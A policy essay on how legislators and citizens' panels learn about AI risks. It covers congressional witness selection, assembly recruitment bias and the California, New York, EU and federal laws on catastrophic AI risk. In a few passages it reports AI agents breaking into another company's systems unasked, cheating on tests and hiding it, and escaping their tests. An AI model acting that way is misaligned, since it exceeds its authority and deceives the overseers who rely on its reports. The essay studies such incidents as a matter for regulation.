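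Revel and Pénigaud argue more broadly that citizens' assemblies have so far "struggled to redefine the terms" of the issues they are given. Sponsors and organising committees choose the experts, set the priorities and control the pace, and the members treat the question almost as a mathematical problem to solve. The Swiss and Belgian assemblies on AI fit this description only partly, because their questions were broad enough to include catastrophe but the members largely passed it over.

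There are counter-examples. South Australia's jury rejected the whole plan for a nuclear waste store, though its question invited this with the words "if any". The Americans who ranked AI risks in 2023 changed the subject from harms to oversight without any such invitation. They may have found this easier than an assembly's members would, because they answered an online survey alone and owed nothing to a group or its organisers. Revel and Pénigaud do not count how many assemblies have tried to change their question, so the claim is a reasonable impression rather than a measured rate.

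Revel and Pénigaud would like to remove the framing, including the organisers' list of options, by having AI language models put open questions to people, prompt them to reflect and then summarise what they wrote. But someone still has to choose the first question, and the model selects which facts and counterarguments to offer. Revel works for Meta, and a tool of this kind would probably run on a model from one of the companies whose products people were discussing. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using such summaries to make binding decisions.

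The best topic may be one that is neither too open nor tied to one technology. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* (2001) compares two conferences held a month apart in 1998, a Swiss one on electricity and society and a French one on genetically modified crops. It judges the Swiss conference a success and the French one a failure, and suggests that such conferences work better when they concern a product, such as electricity, rather than a technology. This is plausible, because people asked about electricity can compare several ways of producing it or consider using less, while people asked about modified crops may feel that they can only accept or refuse them. But two conferences in different countries are not much evidence. If the idea is right, an assembly could do better with "How should society get new medicines, and what dangers would it accept to get them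 faster?" than with "What should we do about AI?"

### Who testifies in Congress

The best data on who legislators listen to come from Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?* They gathered the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional committee hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted them into 18 types. These are the main ones, with companies, trade associations and farming groups combined:

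| Witnesses | Share |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| Business | 17.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress, including its own support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations, such as veterans' groups | 9.4% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Citizens with no organisation | 2.8% |
| Labour unions | 2.3% |

Business had twice as many witnesses as think tanks and universities, but government officials outnumbered both. The table above, by contrast, lists witnesses for six congressional hearings on AI, from Sam Altman's first appearance in May 2023 to "Rogue AI" in September 2026. People from companies held 12 of the 22 seats, and no federal official held one. Leach also counted many industry witnesses in the "Oversight of A.I." series. These six hearings are not a random sample, and other committees have questioned officials about AI.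 But the contrast makes sense. Ban and colleagues say federal agencies have an information advantage on the policies they carry out. With advanced AI, the companies have that advantage, because they build the models and see the incidents first.

The committee that handles a subject also affects who testifies. Officials dominated the witness lists of the House committees on armed services and foreign affairs, while business was relatively prominent on the lists of the committees on banking, agriculture, and energy and commerce. The witnesses will therefore change when a danger moves from one committee to another, much as Baumgartner and Jones would expect.

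Ban and colleagues also found that committees invite different people at different stages. When a hearing has no bill attached, committees call more witnesses from universities, think tanks and federal agencies. Once there is a specific bill, they call more from unions, trade associations and membership groups, partly to learn how the people it would affect will react. This puts people threatened by remote risks at a disadvantage. Companies that would have to pay for a safety rule are easy to identify and have associations to speak for them, but the people the rule might save from a disaster in 2035 don't know who they are and have no association to represent them.

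One study measured how analytical testimony was by counting certain words in House transcripts, such as words about reasoning. Officials and researchers used the largest share of these words, and ordinary citizens and religious representatives the smallest. The difference between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. Word counts can't show whether the reasoning is good, and a witness could explain a catastrophic risk clearly in plain language. Still, the difference suggests that committees get somewhat different information depending on whom they invite.

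Congress has also become worse at finding technical witnesses. The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its 1970s peak. After Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the committees that had relied most on information from within Congress invited far fewer scientific and technical witnesses, apparently because the office's staff had helped committees decide whom to ask and what to ask them.

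### The chance that a warning is in the room

A simple calculation shows how much the size of a panel matters. Suppose 5 percent of the experts on a subject believe that a particular danger is serious, and organisers pick their speakers at random. The chance that none of n speakers holds this view is 0.95^n, so the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − 0.95^n

| Experts chosen | Example of a group this size | Chance that at least one holds the view | One person's share of the group |
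|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A typical AI hearing | 19% | 25% |
| 10 | An average congressional hearing, 1960–2018 | 40% | 10% |
| 15 | A small expert panel | 54% | 7% |
| 22 | The experts at the British waste conference | 68% | 5% |
| 272 | The Delphi study of AI risks | More than 99.99% | 0.4% |

Four in five hearings with four random witnesses would miss the warning. A committee would need 59 witnesses to be 95 percent sure of including it. Holding six hearings with four different witnesses each would raise the chance of including it at least once to 71 percent.

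Including people with a minority view doesn't ensure that they are heard. If 5 percent of experts held such a view, a panel of 272 would include about 14 of them, but the median would not reflect their view and their written comments would compete with those of 258 others. At a hearing, a single dissenter among four witnesses gets a quarter of the speaking time, which is far more than a 5 percent share would seem to justify. Legislators might conclude that the field is evenly divided when it isn't. A committee can reduce this problem by asking each witness how many of their colleagues agree with them, but it can't ask about a danger that nobody mentioned.

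Legislators choose witnesses who fit their legislative goals and political interests, according to Ban, Park and You's *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025). The committee's staff suggest names, members of the majority recommend others, and the chair decides. The chair can therefore make sure a hearing includes a warning about catastrophic AI risk, or almost certainly keep one out unless the minority party uses its right to call a witness.

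The Senate hearing of July 2023 shows how much the choice of witnesses can shape testimony. Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all warned about severe risks. If only 5 percent of experts held such views, three experts chosen at random would all hold them one time in 8,000. Even if half of all experts did, it would happen one time in eight. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, evidently wanted to hear about these risks. The 272 experts in the Delphi study, nearly all of them risk specialists, weren't a random sample either.

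Experts also choose whether to testify. Those who have resigned from AI companies in protest are often eager to speak, while someone who thinks the danger is negligible may not want to spend a day in Washington explaining why. The calculation is still useful for comparison, because a series of hearings with far more or fewer warnings than a random draw would produce probably reflects someone's choices.

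### How volunteering skews a lottery

Citizens' assemblies choose members by lot to avoid this kind of hand-picking, but a lottery can only choose among people who are willing to come. According to Revel and Pénigaud, 8 to 13 percent of those invited typically accept. For the Swiss assembly on AI, under 3 percent were interested and free. Those who accept tend to have more education, more free time and more interest in the subject than those who don't.

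Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, 4,000 with a degree and 6,000 without. If 15 percent of the graduates and 5 percent of the others accept, there are 600 graduate volunteers and 300 without a degree. Drawing 60 members at random from these volunteers would produce about 40 graduates, whereas a group that resembled the population would have 24.

Organisers correct this with quotas. They draw 24 members from the 600 graduates and 36 from the 300 others. Counted from the original invitations, both groups then have the same 0.6 percent chance of a seat, although a volunteer without a degree has a 12 percent chance and a graduate volunteer has 4 percent. Organisers can also use quotas for age, sex and region.

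Quotas work only for characteristics that the organisers measure. If half the people at every education level are worried about AI, and they are twice as likely to volunteer as the rest, two-thirds of the volunteers at each level will be worried, and so will about 40 of the 60 members. The assembly will match the census on education but be much more worried than the public. If the subject attracts enthusiasts instead, the assembly will be more optimistic than the public. Organisers can ask about attitudes when they recruit and add a quota for them, as the Swiss did for political position.

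Pollsters can give extra weight to the answers of people who are scarce in the sample, but reweighting can't make up for people missing from a discussion. If an assembly has no nurses, its members won't hear from one what happens in a hospital when the computers fail, however their votes are weighted.

Researchers sometimes also balance groups so that they can compare them fairly. In a later Meta forum on generative AI, the organisers made the participants and a control group of about 1,000 similar in their attitudes to AI (Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*). Both groups could still differ from the public in the same way. Participants were more likely to use AI after the forum, and in Turkey the share who had used it rose from nearly 70 to 84 percent.

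A representative sample can also shrink to a few volunteers. The Collective Intelligence Project's 1,000 Americans matched the census on age, sex, income and region. To find the six who then met OpenAI in person, the organisers contacted the first few people who had expressed interest and checked that they were serious. The six spoke mostly about overreliance, and two of them described losing the ability to think or decide for themselves. Nobody can tell whether six randomly chosen participants would have brought up something else.

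### An hour with one speaker

A balanced group with a good question can still hear from only one side. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the event affected the audience's estimates of that risk. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments Kestin had collected beforehand, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

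About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 percent to 70 percent. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher answered 5 percent to a similar question that didn't assume unimpeded development.

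The rise of 20 points sounds larger than it was. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the next one up. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Those who knew least about the subject changed most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
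|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares interpret the higher estimates and greater confidence as people updating their beliefs. But a fluent speaker could equally have produced the same result by persuading people who had few counterarguments. Only two experts changed their answers, which is too few to mean much. The survey also asked about earlier familiarity with the subject only after the event, when people surprised by the talk may have felt they had known very little.

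The Harvard audience chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, 70 percent of American voters polled in 2023 agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Half of the audience didn't complete both surveys, and those who left early may have been the least convinced.

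Soares was the speaker, co-wrote the paper and has a book to sell. Kestin, the other author, was the moderator. They disclose this in the paper and list the self-selected audience, possible social pressure and the single speaker among its limitations. They had no control group and did not survey people again weeks later, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

Those weaknesses make the study poor evidence about the probability of extinction and modest evidence about persuasion. But other events also suggest that audiences move towards what they have just heard. The Swiss assembly, where none of the named speakers was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk, ended with a more favourable view of AI, and the Belgian panel worried less after its demonstrations. This matters for Congress because most members are new to the subject, and at Bernie Sanders's private briefing they could hear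 three worried experts with nobody from the companies to answer them.

Organisers could test how much the choice of speakers matters by recruiting 400 randomly chosen residents for a day on AI risks and assigning them at random to four groups of 100. One group would hear a researcher who expects catastrophe, another a sceptic, and a third both, while the fourth would only read a neutral briefing. Everyone would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before the day, straight after it and three months later, and list the dangers they think legislators should look at. If the groups' estimates were similar, organisers could worry less about the speaker list. If the estimates were far apart, a legislator reading any citizens' panel's report should look first at who spoke to the panel.

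## Which AI harms reached legislation

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on severe AI risks, and the laws cover much the same dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control. Officials had written down versions of all three by autumn 2023. The laws therefore trace back to private negotiations as well as to hearings and expert panels.

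### The list of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House published voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised to test their models for dangers including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and the ability to copy themselves. Four days later Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned the Senate about biological weapons and loss of control, publicly explaining dangers that the commitments already covered. Officials and companies had negotiated the commitments in private, so outsiders can't tell who proposed each item.

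On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI covering models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 calculations in training. The same day, the G7 group of rich democracies published a code of conduct for AI developers, with a list of risks that closely followed the White House commitments. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but by then the threshold had appeared in a California bill and the G7 list in European law.

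### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. Its sponsors, the outside groups that help write and promote a bill in California, included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk. The bill's "critical harms" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

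SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He asked for advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

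The working group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and finished its report that June. It argued that governments need not see a harm before acting on it, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The group was uncertain whether those who warn of the most extreme AI risks are right, but wrote that if they are, doing nothing would be extremely harmful. This is an argument from expected loss, though the group gave no probability. In the final version, the group also noted that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since March.

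The group took no position on any particular bill. Since early 2025 Wiener had been promoting Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), then a modest bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July, about three weeks after the group's report, he added provisions on safety frameworks and incident reports, which fit its recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

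| Provision | SB 1047 | Working group's report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No recommendation | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No recommendation | Not required |
| Safety plan | Write one and publish a redacted copy | Disclose safety practices and testing | Large developers publish a framework and follow it |
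| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Independent assessments, with legal protection for researchers | Disclose how outside assessors are used |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for later violations | No recommendation | $1 million per violation |

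Incident reporting is the easiest provision to trace from the working group's report to SB 53, although SB 1047 had already included it. After studying how other industries report accidents and near misses, the group recommended combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, starting with a narrow definition of an incident. SB 53 accordingly requires developers to report a narrowly defined set of "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, and allows members of the public to report them too. The law's 15-day deadline, five times as long as SB 1047's, did not come from the group.

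The working group discussed biological weapons and loss of control, but SB 1047 had already covered the first directly and the second through its shutdown rule, so the group added no new danger to the law. The duty attached to those dangers did change. SB 1047 would have prohibited companies from releasing certain models, while SB 53 requires them to explain how they decide whether to release a model.

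Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 selected models by the computing power used to train them, whatever setting they were used in. SB 53 does the same, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Neither bill covers small but dangerous models. Newsom may have come to accept the threshold because the duties attached to it were now lighter, which suggests that the duties had been the larger obstacle.

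### New York copied California twice

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had enacted anything. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resembles SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. It barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's formula would have set the same limits for a model that cost $100 million in computing.

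Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. They based the amended version on California's SB 53. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, citing the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White, in an analysis published by the law firm Wiley, write that its thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's.

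The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) borrows some of its findings word for word from California. The findings list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI, a phrase from California, where wildfires are a more natural priority. They also include a sentence about building a "robust and transparent evidence environment" that originated with California's expert working group. New York commissioned no such panel. California's findings give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risks, while New York's mention catastrophic risks without examples.

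Under the 2025 version of New York's law, a critical harm could arise through weapons or through crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The current definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), add cyberattacks and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law now lists more dangers but does less to stop them. It no longer bans deploying unreasonably risky models, and its largest penalties are $1 million and $3 million.

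The amendment also changed which warnings the state will hear about. Under the 2025 text, a company had to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents entered another company's systems unasked, would probably have qualified. The current law has four kinds of critical safety incident:

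- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last could apply. Chris Painter of METR told senators that the agents had tried to cheat on their tests and hide it, which sounds like deception. But OpenAI would have had to conclude that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and its lawyers could have argued either way. California's definition is the same. A serious near miss, the kind of event nuclear regulators learn most from, could go unreported in both states.

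New York requires developers to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days that JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives for California's SB 53. New York's law also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. These reports are exempt from public disclosure. From January 2028, legislators will get an anonymised account each year, along with any changes to the law that the responsible office recommends.

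New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers have until then to register. The office that will run it got its first full-time employee in September 2026, and Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a kill switch (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois passed its own law in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, groups the three state laws as requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

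### The European Union's systemic risks

The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use, such as screening job applicants or controlling machinery. It had no rules for general models, which can be put to many uses. EU governments began to add such rules in 2022, and ChatGPT's release that November made the gap obvious. The European Parliament voted for duties on general models in June 2023.

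That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and proposed that companies write their own codes of conduct. Young European developers, notably Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. The compromise of December 2023 put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with "systemic risk". The act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The act does not require a minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as systemic.

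The act's examples of systemic risk, given in its preamble, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, and a chain reaction that could affect a whole city. Much of this list, including the chain reaction, comes from the G7 code of October 2023, so officials from seven governments had settled those examples before the Parliament and the member states finished negotiating the act.

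A code of practice would turn the examples into specific duties. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft it, and nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment on the drafts. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency.

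Participants fought hardest over the list of risks that every developer of a top model would have to assess:

- The first draft, in November 2024, listed six: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.
- The second draft, in December, narrowed discrimination to illegal discrimination.
- The third draft, in March 2025, kept four on the compulsory list: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It moved discrimination to a list of further risks that developers might consider, and automated AI research was no longer a separate entry.
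- The final code, in July 2025, kept the same four. It also required developers to go through a wider set of possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide whether any were systemic.

The third draft angered people who cared about present harms. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act wrote to the Commission to object that the draft made protecting fundamental rights and democracy largely voluntary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, withdrew from the process. The chairs had a legal argument for the change, because the act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, and small models can discriminate too. But the preamble lists discrimination as an example of systemic risk, which supported the critics, and the final text partly met their demands.

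In American hearings, senators asked more about scams and election fakes than about extinction. In the European drafting, catastrophic risks kept their place but discrimination did not. This was probably partly because several of the chairs worked on AI safety. The specialists were also turning a legal category into tests, and researchers already had tests for weapons knowledge and hacking but no agreed way to measure large-scale discrimination by a general model.

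Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it went beyond the act and created legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A thousand people may have had a say in the code, but the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the large developers had attended dedicated workshops with the chairs while other participants had much less access.

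The code is stricter than the state laws in two ways. Signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, a requirement that California dropped. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description better than the state definitions, although OpenAI's agent was experimental and the rules focus on models on the European market. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

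### Congress: a roadmap, a duty and a caucus

The closed forums of 2023 led to a roadmap that four senators published in May 2024. Its most prominent figure was $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. It also asked Senate committees to define artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and to assess how likely it is and how large its risks would be. Few documents from any legislature have asked for both assessments. There is no sign in the bills and talks of 2026 that a committee had done this work.

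In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Also in 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

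The September talks between Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar came closest to producing a law. Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters on 11 September that the bill would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as AI that helps to design nuclear or biological weapons.

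Rozen followed up three days later with *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. According to the full text, which Ya Libnan reprinted, the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test products, but Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

In public, the negotiators described different dangers from the one that reportedly prompted their talks. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that people close to the talks said the main motive was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon feared that people would lose control of AI. Cruz, however, said that the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and Cantwell wanted national laboratories to test for cyberattacks and weapons. The federal government has laboratories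 and laws for weapons, but nobody has a settled test for whether an AI system will escape human control.

OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Trump said existing law was enough. John Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill was impossible before the November elections and unlikely in the weeks after them. Kennedy's bill, which Rand Paul blocked, would have left companies in control of the kill switch. When the talks stalled, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the elections.

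On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stricter laws, which they could not do under the Senate proposal. The bill did not yet exist, and Beyer was still asking experts to advise on the wording.

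The same day, Beyer, Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. As an informal group, it can't hold official hearings, issue subpoenas or vote a bill out of committee. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) gives catastrophic misuse and loss of control as reasons for forming it, and cites the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Counting its three co-chairs, the caucus began with 29 members, about one in 15 of the House, including eight Republicans. Wheatley's *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (2026) leaves out the co-chairs and so counts 26 members, seven of them Republicans.

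The caucus plans to have developers, experts and officials brief members after serious incidents. This could make private briefings a routine part of the House's response, and because the caucus includes both parties, it might avoid the one-sided guest lists of September. Agreeing on a bill will be harder because its members include Obernolte and Trahan, who want to override state laws for three years, as well as Jacobs and Maloy, who want to let states go further.

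| Text | Severe harms it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Nearly the same | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, others case by case | Duties in force, fines possible since August 2026 |
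| Senate duty of care | Biological and nuclear threats, perhaps cyberattacks | No agreed bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security | Outline only |

Any bill that Congress does not pass before new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### No law from a lay panel

Laws on catastrophic AI risk have drawn on expert reports, hearings and the G7's list. None has come from a citizens' assembly or a consensus conference, and the results of public deliberation in California and Belgium came after the laws.

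The closest case concerns a lesser harm, scam advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and brought together about 450 people online to discuss the problem. Participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for losses. That summer, parliament passed an anti-fraud law with similar rules. The ministry had asked about a harm people saw on their phones every day, and it could draft rules based on their answers.

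Assemblies have also led to laws on much harder subjects. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee was assigned to examine its report, a referendum followed in May 2018, and parliament legislated before the end of the year. None of the AI panels had a committee assigned to examine its results. The panels said nothing about catastrophic risk, which made a law on it unlikely, but without a committee even a clear recommendation might not have led to one.

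### What explains the outcome

Legislators finished the California, New York and EU laws before the break-in at Hugging Face, so incidents can't explain them. Incidents do help explain what Congress has attempted since, because the launch of the caucus and the outline of the SAFE AI Act both referred to models that had escaped their tests. The year with the most alarming incidents has so far produced no federal law, but four months is a short time for Congress, and that may change in 2027.

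Public opinion is also a weak explanation. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. Support was already broad in 2024, when polls commissioned by SB 1047's backers showed most Californians in favour, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Public support hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so it can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed another a year later. Legislators also can't infer from support for "guardrails" whether to worry more about viruses or voice fraud.

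Lobbying better explains which duties are missing from the laws than which dangers they list. California and New York both dropped their bans on releasing unreasonably risky models and sharply cut the penalties, but kept or expanded their lists of dangers. A company loses far more when a court can stop its product than when a law mentions biological weapons. New York concedes in its findings that the main developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly makes existing practice compulsory and standard.

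But legislators may have chosen transparency requirements over bans out of caution. AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and California's working group reasoned along similar lines. Companies would prefer transparency to bans whether or not this argument is sound, so the final texts can't show whether the argument or the companies' preferences decided the outcome. Companies also disagreed among themselves. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and later proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models, while OpenAI preferred Senate talks that Anthropic distrusted.

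The way staff draft bills best explains which dangers the laws cover. Aides rarely have time to survey every way AI could kill people, so they start from a text that others have already negotiated. California's bill used the threshold from a White House order, the European act used the G7's examples, and New York used California's definitions, including its mention of wildfires. Early lists are therefore very influential, and later laws repeat their omissions. New York's law, like California's, leaves out a blackout caused by an ordinary error.
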